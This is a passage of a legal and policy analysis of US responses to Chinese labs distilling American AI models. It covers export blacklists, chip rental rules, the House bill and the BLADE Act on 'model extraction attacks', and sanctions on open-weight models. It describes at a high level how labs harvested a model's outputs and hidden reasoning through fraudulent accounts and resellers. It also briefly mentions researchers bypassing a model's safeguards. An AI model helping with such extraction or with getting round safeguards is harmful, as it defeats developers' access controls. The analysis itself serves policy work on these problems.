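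Just Security would leave PAIPA out of the first round, arguing that it would mostly duplicate the recommended trade blacklist and new executive order, but on "less settled legal footing". The IAPS proposal is similar, since it asks only for an assessment and both accept that the legal theory is untested. They differ on whether the government should put effort into that theory when it has other options.

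Anthropic's September disclosures strengthen the case for using PAIPA against some labs more than others. DeepSeek and Moonshot now face a specific accusation that they took withheld reasoning. Anthropic says MiniMax instead set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect users' conversations with American models. MiniMax had by far the most exchanges in the February disclosure, but it would be the hardest of IAPS's three targets to sanction for trade-secret theft. An assessment should therefore begin with what each lab obtained rather than how many questions it asked.

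Sokhansanj worries that if the government declares distillation itself to be trade-secret theft, American companies may start using the same theory against each other, and they would have many opportunities to do so. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. The State Department could reduce this risk by basing any designation on the hidden reasoning and the deception used to get it, and saying nothing about ordinary answers.

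### The objection from scraped data

American developers trained their models on other people's work, often without asking. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle claims that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries, according to Fortune (2026). Sony and Warner sued Anthropic in August 2026, alleging that it had illegally torrented and scraped copyrighted works, including tens of thousands of musical compositions, according to Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026). Critics ask why Anthropic should be able to train on other people's work and then stop others from training on Claude's answers.

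The US government faces the same criticism. On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department told the court in the New York Times's case against OpenAI that training a model on copyrighted text is fair use. Eight days later the NSA, CISA and the FBI condemned Chinese labs for training on American models' outputs. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) argues that Washington cannot consistently hold both positions.

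The government's position is consistent only if it objects to how the labs got the answers. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, and it does not excuse someone who uses a stolen password to reach the material. War on the Rocks similarly treats systematic fraud as the wrong, not distillation itself. But if the government objects to training on another company's output without permission, Klaassen is right.

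Just Security adds that authors can sue American developers in American courts, whereas Chinese labs are largely beyond their reach, and that copied abilities may end up in Chinese military systems. These are good reasons for the government to treat the cases differently, and they support a sanctions order based on national security. But PAIPA requires both a threat to the country and a stolen trade secret, and these reasons do not help to show that a lab took one.

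Fraud may also distinguish the Chinese labs from Anthropic less clearly than Anthropic would like. Reddit accuses Anthropic of bypassing technical safeguards, breaking access restrictions and misrepresenting its compliance. Judging by Variant's summary of the case, Reddit does not allege anything like 20,000 fake accounts, and no court has ruled on whether the accusations are true. If Reddit proves them, Anthropic will find it harder to argue that only the Chinese labs evaded the rules to get their training data.

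## What do trade blacklists and investment bans add?

The Commerce Department can cut a foreign lab off from American chips without deciding whether a model's answers are a trade secret. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a trade blacklist called the Entity List, and theft is not one of the criteria for adding a company to it. Two other lists cut a company off from American investors or from the Pentagon's suppliers. A company on any of these lists keeps its property and bank accounts, so a government can use the lists before it is ready to freeze a company's assets.

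### The Entity List

BIS may list a foreign party if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Just Security calls this a relatively low threshold. Officials need facts about the particular company, but they don't have to prove them as a prosecutor would. Anthropic's records of fraudulent accounts would probably supply those facts, but officials would still have to connect them to national security or foreign policy.

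The list rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a permanent law, so the president does not have to declare an emergency. The act's wording fits AI theft a little awkwardly, because the provision that creates the list, quoted in Moloney's *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (2025), refers to weapons, terrorism, military programmes that pose a threat and attacks on critical infrastructure, but not to commercial copying. Other parts of the act mention American leadership in technology, but BIS would have a stronger case with evidence that copied models reach the Chinese military. Moloney expects courts to uphold broad national-security listings if companies challenge them.

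The End-User Review Committee, made up of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. It can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Just Security proposes offering labs clear terms for getting off the list, but a single department could keep a lab on it even after the lab had met those terms.

Once BIS lists a company, anyone, American or not, needs a licence to send it items covered by US export rules. These rules cover American goods, software and technology anywhere in the world, and some foreign products made with American technology. Chinese companies already need a licence for the most advanced AI chips, so listing one mainly extends the requirement to more ordinary items and makes BIS less likely to grant licences. In January 2026 the Trump administration began considering sales of some powerful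 chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to Chinese commercial buyers case by case. Just Security proposes that BIS close that route to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax by listing all three with a presumption that it will refuse licences. The government has so far withheld DeepSeek's listing.

The Entity List restricts what people send to a company, but not what they buy from it. Apple, for example, has been trying to buy memory chips from the Chinese manufacturer YMTC, which has been on the list since 2022, according to Lowe's *The “China Threat” Lists Hadn’t Been Talking*, a paper from the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator. A listed AI lab could likewise keep selling its model to American customers.

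The precedent for AI is Zhipu (Z.ai), which BIS listed in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation through AI. Just Security argues that the same reasoning applies to large-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts, where the facts are more specific. But those facts concern a different kind of conduct, and BIS would still have to explain how copying Claude helps the Chinese military.

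In an older case that is closer to theft, the Commerce Department in October 2018 listed Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker accused of stealing memory-chip designs from the American company Micron. The department justified the listing by saying that Jinhua's production threatened the survival of American companies that supplied the US military. A US judge acquitted Jinhua of the theft in 2024, but the listing had not depended on that allegation. BIS could similarly argue that cheap copies of American models undercut developers on which the Pentagon relies.

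Zhipu's later history gives less support for blacklisting more labs. Anthropic says Zhipu was distilling Claude in June and July 2026, about a year and a half after it was blacklisted. Zhipu has also continued to train large models. The blacklisting may have slowed Zhipu down, but it left open several ways of getting American technology.

### Subsidiaries and the Affiliates Rule

One way around a BIS listing is to set up a new company. BIS's restrictions have historically applied only to the companies it names, not to companies they own, as the law firm Fenwick explains. BIS has no permanent equivalent to OFAC's 50 percent rule, so the new subsidiaries that Kharon documented could keep buying.

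BIS tried to fix this on 29 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule. The rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). If a company's owners face different licensing policies, Lowe notes, BIS applies the strictest one. This makes evasion harder, but exporters can no longer just check a customer's name against a list. They also have to find out who owns the customer, which can be difficult in China.

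The rule was in force for about six weeks. After President Trump met President Xi in South Korea, Washington suspended it for a year, and in exchange China suspended the worldwide application of its new export controls on rare earths, as Squire Patton Boggs (2025) reports. The US suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. On the same day as the US extension, China extended its own pauses by two months, including its pause on export controls against 16 American entities, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026).

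Until January, a listed lab's wholly owned subsidiary can often buy goods that its parent cannot, as long as the seller does not know that the goods will end up with the parent. Whether this gap closes after that depends on trade talks in which AI theft is a minor issue.

### Rented chips

A lab can also train a model on chips it doesn't own. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A lab in Beijing could therefore use chips in Malaysia that would have needed a licence to be shipped to it. The New York Times reported that the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre for Alibaba, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*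 (2026).

A rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it, but the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. Treasury and Commerce had just fallen out over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers and is under investigation over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Bessent had said Commerce was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

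The rule controls the chips rather than the rental contract. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced AI chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies or their subsidiaries. The same applies to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre in Thailand starts serving Chinese labs on that scale, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that were already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to get one.

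"Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS uses this measure of computing power to account for both a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of those chips. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips, each with about the same score as an H100.

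BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, so an operator cannot get under the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings. A lab might still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators. That would be more useful for answering customers' questions than for a large training run, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly.

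The rule also seems to leave out data centres in the United States. A chip that an American cloud company buys and installs in Virginia never leaves the country, so there is no export to license. If that reading is right, Just Security's proposed ban on American cloud companies renting training compute to named labs would add a restriction that the rule lacks.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is badly targeted as a response to misappropriation, because it applies to Chinese companies whether or not they have copied anything. The rule mentions "algorithmic theft" only as one of the harmful things an adversary might do with a powerful model. A lab that closes all its fraudulent accounts remains under the same restriction. BIS could change that by considering distillation when it decides on licences, since it will review applications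 case by case.

The rule also removes the export classification for AI model weights, which the Biden administration created in January 2025 and BIS never enforced. Removing it makes little difference to case A, because hackers who steal weights do not apply for licences. Prosecutors may lose an extra charge against an employee who sends weights abroad, unless the recipient is on the Entity List.

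### What has slowed Z.ai and Moonshot?

On 26 November, a week after the rule took effect, The Business Times reported that two Chinese labs had run into trouble or expected to. Its anonymous sources described two causes, American developers' own defences against distillation and the new rule:

| Lab | Effect | Cause given | Had it happened by 26 November? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, missed a planned November release | partly better safeguards against distillation | yes |
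| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 slips further, to early 2027 or later | the remote-access rule | no, the source said it could |
| Moonshot | the gap between major releases grows from six months to a year or more | loss of overseas computing power | no, and only if Moonshot loses all of it |

The one delay that had already happened therefore came partly from the developers' defences, and no one attributed any of it to the rule. Only one person linked the delay to those defences, so the evidence is thin, but it counts against Just Security's description of technical defences as little more than triage. Just Security says these defences leave labs' incentives unchanged, yet a lab has less reason to distil if the answers it collects no longer help it finish a model on time.

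Z.ai has also kept releasing models. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model about a quarter the size of the planned GLM-5.5. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match much larger models.

### Controls on the models themselves

BIS might instead control access to American models. It did this once, for a reason unrelated to distillation. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most powerful models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another US company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities. Anthropic could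 not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The Commerce Department often sends such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. This one covered every foreigner, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls that breadth unprecedented.

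The legal basis was also new. The letter cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Both depend on treating the use of a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown points out that this contradicts years of BIS advice. The House had also passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

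Legion LegalTech, an American legal-software company with developers in Canada, sued the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). It asked the court to strike down the directive, arguing in part that the directive exceeded the government's authority under the statute. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted a group of trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5. Four days later, after Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, Lutnick wrote that the company "no longer required" a licence for either model (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Legion then dropped its suit, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court never decided whether BIS had the power it used.

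That power would matter a lot in case C. If giving a foreign company access to a model is an export, a lab on the Entity List needs a licence to use Claude. But Anthropic would be the exporter, so it could be liable for failing to spot a lab that deceived it, as it could under a sanctions ban on access. The November rule avoids this problem because it puts the duty on people who handle chips.

### Lists for investors and the Pentagon

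Americans may not buy publicly traded shares or bonds of companies on the Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies (the NS-CMIC List), though they may still do other business with them. OFAC administers the list under an emergency order that President Trump signed in 2020 and President Biden later revised. The Treasury can add a company only if it finds that the company operates in China's defence or surveillance-technology sector, or that it owns or belongs to a company that does.

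The effect of an investment ban on an AI lab would depend on how the lab raises money. A ban would be serious for Alibaba and could also hurt Zhipu and MiniMax, which went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. A lab with no publicly traded shares or bonds would lose nothing directly, although private investors might worry about whether they could ever sell their stakes to Americans.

Under section 1260H of the defence act for 2021, the Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies it finds to be "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The list can include commercial businesses that contribute to China's defence industry, as well as companies that the Chinese military owns or controls. Lowe reports that it includes Alibaba, Tencent and the carmaker BYD. Some members of Congress asked the Pentagon in December 2025 to add DeepSeek.

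For years the 1260H list was mostly a warning. In June 2026 the Pentagon stopped buying goods and services directly from listed companies, and from June 2027 it will not buy anything that includes their components or services. A contractor whose software relies on one of Alibaba's AI services may then have to replace that service. Other agencies have begun to use the list too. The Federal Communications Commission, for example, no longer accepts safety certificates for wireless devices from laboratories owned or controlled by companies on this list or several others.

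Neither list depends on theft. A lab might qualify for both by selling the Chinese military a model it developed honestly, and stealing Claude's weights might not qualify it for either if it used them only to run a shopping assistant. Just Security nevertheless recommends using both lists against the distilling labs, because Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models could support the necessary findings. It also expects the military label to discourage foreign investors and universities from working with the labs. The label may have that effect, but it gives a lab little reason to stop copying, because the Pentagon would have no more reason to take Alibaba off the list if Alibaba ended all its distillation campaigns.

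## What would the bills in Congress change?

Two bills would let the government sanction distillation directly, without evidence that a lab took a trade secret or worked with the Chinese military. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) on 15 April. On 5 August Senator Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, and three colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act. It copies most of the House bill's wording but would require ("shall") rather than allow ("may") the president to freeze a distiller's assets.

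### What counts as a model extraction attack

Both bills define a model extraction attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve" another AI model. The extraction must also meet at least one of these conditions:

- it gets around the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- it relies on fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
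- it breaks terms of use that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to build another model.

Officials may infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume and timing of the requests or the use of many accounts together. The drafters seem to have had in mind evidence like MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

The definition doesn't require the answers to be secret, and it sets no minimum number of requests. Even a company that paid for Claude under its own name would be an attacker under both bills if it trained a competing model on Claude's answers, because Anthropic's terms forbid that use.

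To count as closed-source, a model must have an American owner that keeps technical information such as the weights private and sets terms for the model's use. Customers must reach it through an interface the owner controls, unless the owner has authorised someone else to host it. Neither bill covers a lab that distils an American open-weight model or a closed model owned by a French company.

The definition was plainly written for case C. Stolen weights (case A) fit less well, especially in the House bill, which refers to "such querying", because a hacker who copies a file has not queried the model. The BLADE Act refers to "such extraction", which could cover a break-in. But neither bill clearly protects a model that its developer has not yet released, because the definition of a closed-source model assumes that customers have access. An employee who leaves with a training method (case B)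 would be even harder to cover. For these cases the government would still need PAIPA or the cyber-sanctions order.

Unlike the cyber-sanctions order, neither bill has a clause on receiving what someone else extracted. SenseTime, which bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, could argue that it never queried Claude itself, evaded any controls or accepted any terms.

### Which countries and people the bills cover

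Both bills name China (including Hong Kong and Macau) and Russia as countries of concern. The Commerce Department could add other countries that are under a US arms embargo. The bills cover people and companies in these countries, subsidiaries of companies based there, and anyone acting under the direction of such a company.

A final clause covers any foreign person who carries out or attempts a model extraction attack, wherever that person is, which makes the country list much less important. The clause would cover the university group in Seoul that trains a small model on a few thousand of Claude's answers. If Commerce identified the group under the BLADE Act, the president would have to freeze its assets or issue a waiver.

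The country list matters more for people who sell access. Both bills cover "fraudulent account network providers", meaning foreigners who knowingly supply accounts that get around a developer's location restrictions. But the bills would require Commerce to identify a provider only if it is itself "of concern". A reseller in Singapore with no Chinese owner or controller might fall outside that requirement if it sold accounts but extracted nothing itself.

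In another respect this definition is too broad, because the buyer does not have to distil anything. Everyone located in China is a person of concern, so a student in Beijing who sold two friends access to Claude would technically be a provider. The bills exempt services that only disguise users' locations to let them speak freely online, but the student's sale would not qualify.

### From assessment to penalty

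In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee amended Huizenga's bill to put the Commerce Department in charge instead of the State Department. The table uses the amended version, which Huizenga refiled in June as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

| Provision | House bill | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of who is attacking or supplying accounts | Commerce **shall** finish it within 180 days of enactment | same |
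| Report to Congress | Commerce **shall** send it within 210 days, then update it yearly for three years | same, but with four yearly updates |
| Public list of attackers | Commerce **shall** publish it, for up to five years | Commerce **shall** publish it, with no end date |
| Entity List | a committee **shall** vote within 210 days on whether to add attackers, facilitators and their majority-owned affiliates | BIS **shall** add attackers, facilitators and their majority-owned subsidiaries within 210 days |
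| Asset freeze under IEEPA | the president **may** impose it | the president **shall** impose it |
| Exceptions to the freeze | food, medicine and humanitarian aid; US intelligence, law enforcement and national security work; some international obligations | the first two |
| Waiver | none, since the president need not act | the president **may** waive the listing or the freeze in the national interest |

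The assessment must also describe the attackers' methods, estimate how many attacks took place in the previous two years, and identify any foreign government agency that helped. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an article on the House bill, this would show how much each lab relies on distillation, which is not yet publicly known. Officials could determine this only if they can see inside the labs' training, because the developers' records only count requests.

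The public list, called the AI Model Extraction Attackers List, imposes no restrictions. It covers people and companies that carried out or directed an attack in the past year, but not those that only supplied accounts. Neither bill includes a procedure for removal from the list.

The BLADE Act applies both Entity List restrictions and asset freezes to past attacks. Read literally, the House bill requires an Entity List vote only on companies that attack, or help attackers, after Commerce has finished its first assessment. If Commerce takes the full 180 days, the committee will have about a month of new activity to consider before its own deadline. The campaigns of 2026 would not require a vote, although BIS could still list the labs under its ordinary powers. The president could freeze assets over those earlier campaigns, so the House bill's harsher penalty covers older conduct than its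 milder one. That may be a drafting mistake, or a deliberate last chance for the labs to stop.

Both bills would also cover companies at least 50 percent owned by a listed attacker. That would stop a lab from buying through a new, wholly owned subsidiary, even if the general Affiliates Rule stayed suspended. But neither bill specifies when BIS should refuse a licence, so BIS could put a lab on the Entity List, as the BLADE Act requires, and still approve most of its purchases.

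### Should the sanctions be mandatory?

Just Security argues for the House bill's discretionary "may" because a president who can postpone a freeze, attach conditions to it or raise it in negotiations has bargaining power, and a mandatory trigger would remove all of these options. The article was published before the BLADE Act, whose waiver restores much of that freedom. The president could, for example, exempt Moonshot for as long as its campaigns stopped. The president would first have to certify to Congress that the waiver was in the national interest and explain why, but Congress would not vote on it. The BLADE Act sets no time limit on waivers and no deadline for the freeze.

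The argument for making sanctions mandatory, with the word "shall", is that governments have usually done nothing when sanctions were optional. The cyber-sanctions order, for example, has not been used against Chinese AI labs. But PAIPA is also mandatory, and it went unused for three years. Its duty to impose sanctions starts only when officials name someone, and the BLADE Act has the same weakness. Under the BLADE Act, Commerce must determine "which, if any" foreigners are responsible, but it faces no penalty for finishing late or finding nobody.

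As with PAIPA, a mandatory penalty could make officials less willing to name a lab. Commerce could put Alibaba on the House bill's public list without affecting its shareholders, but identifying Alibaba under the BLADE Act would require the president to freeze its assets or issue a waiver. The BLADE Act also lacks PAIPA's milder options, although the Treasury could ease a freeze by issuing general licences.

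The sponsors may not have meant to require sanctions, as their text does. The Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026) says the bill would "authorize" sanctions, which describes the House version better. A compromise would be to keep "may" but require the president to explain to Congress any decision not to sanction a named attacker. That would put pressure on a reluctant administration without attaching financial consequences to every public accusation.

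### What a statute adds to an executive order

An executive order could also avoid the argument about trade secrets, but a lab could argue in court that emergency powers were never meant for breaches of a chatbot's terms of use. A statute would largely remove that objection, because Congress would have clearly authorized sanctions against this specific conduct.

A statute would also last longer than an executive order, though how much longer depends on whether it permits or requires sanctions. Only Congress could repeal the definition, the assessment and the public list. But a president could lift a freeze under the House bill as easily as under an executive order, while the BLADE Act would require a waiver.

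Even the BLADE Act's freeze may depend on a declared emergency. Some sanctions laws expressly waive IEEPA's requirement to declare one, but both bills only direct or allow the president to act "pursuant to" IEEPA, as the 2014 law on economic espionage does. A president could probably rely on the existing emergency over cyberattacks or the one over Chinese technology. If those lapsed, a blocked lab could argue that the freeze had lost its legal basis. The Entity List provisions do not depend on a declared emergency.

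### Does the definition reach too far?

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, an article for the technology-policy think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado (2026) supports the House bill but considers its definition too broad. Maldonado does not think federal sanctions should depend on terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. Maldonado would instead have the definition require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction.

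The wording is a little narrower than this criticism suggests. A customer who breaks an unrelated term, such as a rule against sharing a password, commits an extraction attack only if the purpose was to build or improve another model. But the main point is right, because if Anthropic tightened its terms, more foreign researchers would be exposed to US sanctions without any decision by Congress or the Treasury. Maldonado's definition would leave out the Seoul group and still cover the campaigns Anthropic reported in February.

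Maldonado also asks for explicit protection for academic research, open-source development and security testing. The bills exempt only training that follows the owner's terms or has the owner's permission. A security researcher who tests whether Claude will reveal its hidden reasoning is probably safe anyway, if they do not use the results to build or improve a model. A foreign academic who trains a small model to study distillation has no such defence. American researchers face no direct risk because the bills apply only to foreigners, but their foreign co-authors might be at risk.

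Maldonado also objects that Commerce could put a company on the public list based only on an American competitor's claims. Neither bill sets a standard of proof or requires a public explanation for each name, and both bar Commerce from disclosing a developer's confidential information without permission. The report to Congress must be unclassified, but officials may put the evidence against a particular lab in a classified annex. Maldonado proposes a public summary of the evidence for each listing, which could still protect classified sources.

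### What IAPS would add

In a follow-up memo, IAPS identifies gaps in the House bill that would make it less effective. The BLADE Act, introduced months later, does not fill any of them.

The bills create a channel for developers to report attacks to Commerce, but not to warn each other. Such warnings matter when a lab spreads its requests across several American models, because each developer sees only part of the campaign. Just Security notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already share some information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but that doubts about antitrust law limit what they exchange. IAPS wants the assessment to examine such legal barriers. Just Security proposes a statutory safe harbour, modelled on the one Congress created for cybersecurity information in 2015.

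IAPS also wants Commerce to have express authority to share developers' reports with other agencies, which would help officials decide on sanctions. IAPS would also bar federal agencies from using models made by entities of concern, with exceptions for research and national security, but neither bill contains such a ban.

The boldest proposal would deem every identified attacker to have engaged in activity "connected to the significant theft of trade secrets". IAPS hopes this would make PAIPA available against distillation, so that the president could choose measures short of a freeze. The proposed wording may not be enough, because "connected to" matches none of PAIPA's grounds for sanctions. The president would also have to find that the theft threatened the United States. If Congress wants milder penalties for distillation, it would be simpler to list them in the new law than to treat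 a model's ordinary answers as trade secrets.

### Where the bills stand

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Huizenga's bill 43 to 0 on 22 April. The Senate sent the BLADE Act (S. 5252) to its Banking Committee the day the bill was introduced. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, is one of the bill's sponsors, and two more senators, one from each party, signed on two days after its introduction. PRIA's bill-tracking page, *BLADE Act*, lists no votes on it as of late August.

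Supporters hoped to attach the House bill to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Huizenga's June amendment would have added the House bill's full text as a separate division. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk, while the Senate's version was stalled. The two chambers were still reconciling their texts in October, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows.

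The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, has nine divisions, and none is named after either bill. Division E, where Huizenga wanted his text, now holds a State Department authorisation act. Judging by the titles alone, a shorter version could still be elsewhere, for instance in the division called "Other Matters". *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), a student journal article, was still urging Congress to pass the House bill in mid-November, so it apparently had not become law by then.

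In October, members of both parties introduced a milder bill that may meet less resistance. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

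## Can sanctions reach a model that anyone can download?

On 27 July 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, according to Huxiu's *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. By then the White House had accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model to build it. If OFAC blocked Moonshot, American banks would freeze its money and American suppliers would stop supplying it, but the copies of K3 on other people's computers would still work. Whether Americans could lawfully keep using them depends on what counts as Moonshot's property and on the informational-materials exemption, the IEEPA rule that bars the president from regulating trade in information.

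### Six things a user might do

Blocking sanctions bar Americans from dealing in property in which the target has an interest and from exchanging services with the target. The table applies both prohibitions to K3, leaving the exemption aside for now.

| What an American does | Does Moonshot have an interest in the property? | Does a service pass to or from Moonshot? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
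| Downloads the weights | doubtful once they are public | yes from Moonshot's own site, no from someone else's copy | probably lawful from someone else's copy |
| Runs the model on their own computers | only through the licence, if at all | no | probably lawful |
| Fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular use) | only through the licence, if at all | no, unless Moonshot helps | probably lawful |
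| Hosts it for paying customers | yes, if the host owes Moonshot money or needs its agreement | no, unless Moonshot provides support | lawful only if the host has no deal with Moonshot |
| Pays for Moonshot's own online service | yes, in the payment and the contract | yes | prohibited |
| Sends improvements to Moonshot | yes, if Moonshot has rights in the work | yes | prohibited |

Americans couldn't use Moonshot's own service even if it were free, because the ban covers services they receive without paying. The ban also covers unpaid work for Moonshot, such as submitting a fix for its code. But an engineer who posts an improved version of K3 on a public site isn't working for Moonshot in particular, even if Moonshot later downloads it.

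Many people get open models from Hugging Face, an American company that stores them for developers. If Moonshot uploads K3 through its own account, Hugging Face is providing Moonshot with a service and would probably have to close the account. But another user could then upload the same file.

Few people have the computers to run a model this large, so hosting matters more than downloading. The licence is also most likely to cause problems for hosts. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee says that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. An American host could not sign such an agreement with a blocked lab, but a smaller host that did not need one might be able to keep offering the model.

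Even a free licence creates some risk. OFAC takes a broad view of property and could argue that anyone who runs K3 under Moonshot's licence is dealing in Moonshot's property. One reply is that Moonshot may own no copyright in the model's weights, since a training run produced them and no human wrote them. A second reply comes from a case about cryptocurrency.

### Tornado Cash and software that nobody owns

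Tornado Cash is a program that hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments by mixing many users' coins. The Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. It runs on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that run automatically when someone sends them an instruction. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up their power to change many of these contracts.

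Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury. They lost in a Texas district court in 2023 but won on appeal in November 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The Fifth Circuit held that the unchangeable programs were not property under IEEPA, because property is something a person can own, and nobody could control these programs or keep others from using them. It also rejected the Treasury's argument that the programs were a service, viewing them instead as tools that people might use to provide one. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the SDN List in March 2025.

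Published weights are similar in that Moonshot can't recall K3 or switch off other people's copies. But Moonshot may still have legal rights over those copies, such as the right to require a large user to sign an agreement. The analogy therefore works best for a model whose licence gives away nearly all of these rights. It doesn't apply to Moonshot's website, app or paid service, which Moonshot controls. The decision also binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so OFAC could take a different view elsewhere.

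### How the exemption came about

IEEPA originally protected only personal messages that transferred nothing of value, not publications from embargoed countries. Americans could nominally import these publications, but they had to pay into blocked accounts that the foreign publishers could not touch. After the government seized several shipments of books and magazines, Congress passed an amendment in 1988, sponsored by Representative Howard Berman of California. It barred the president from regulating the import or export of informational materials "directly or indirectly".

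The Treasury read the amendment narrowly, and in 1989 it excluded anything intangible, such as a broadcast. It then refused to let the television network ABC pay Cuba for the rights to the 1991 Pan American Games in Havana, and a court upheld the refusal. Congress responded in 1994 by extending the exemption to information "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The statute's non-exhaustive list of examples includes publications, films, artworks, CD-ROMs and news feeds.

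OFAC still applies three limits, each of which would matter to an AI lab:

- **Works that do not yet exist.** An American could not pay Moonshot to train its next model or to build a custom version of K3. Answers from Moonshot's own service probably fall outside the exemption too, because the model writes each one only after the customer asks.
- **Substantive changes to existing works.** Fine-tuning may count as such a change. If so, a user who fine-tunes K3 would have to rely on the argument that Moonshot has no interest in the copy, while someone who runs it unchanged could also rely on the exemption.
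- **Marketing and business consulting.** An American agency could not promote K3 on Moonshot's behalf.

The leading case on these limits involved Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer who sold Iranian companies ChemPlan, a program that helped chemical producers plan their operations. As Casey and colleagues recount, in 2011 the Third Circuit upheld both his conviction and OFAC's rule on works "not fully created and in existence at the date of the transactions". The court distinguished standard products that circulate widely from products made for a particular buyer. There was evidence that Amirnazmi had tailored ChemPlan to each customer.

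K3's weights are on the safer side of that line, because Moonshot finished them before publication and everyone gets the same file. The decision may also be less persuasive outside the Third Circuit than it once was. The judges deferred to OFAC's reading of an unclear statute, but in 2024 the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies in this way, so a court elsewhere would now have to decide for itself what Congress meant.

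### Are weights information?

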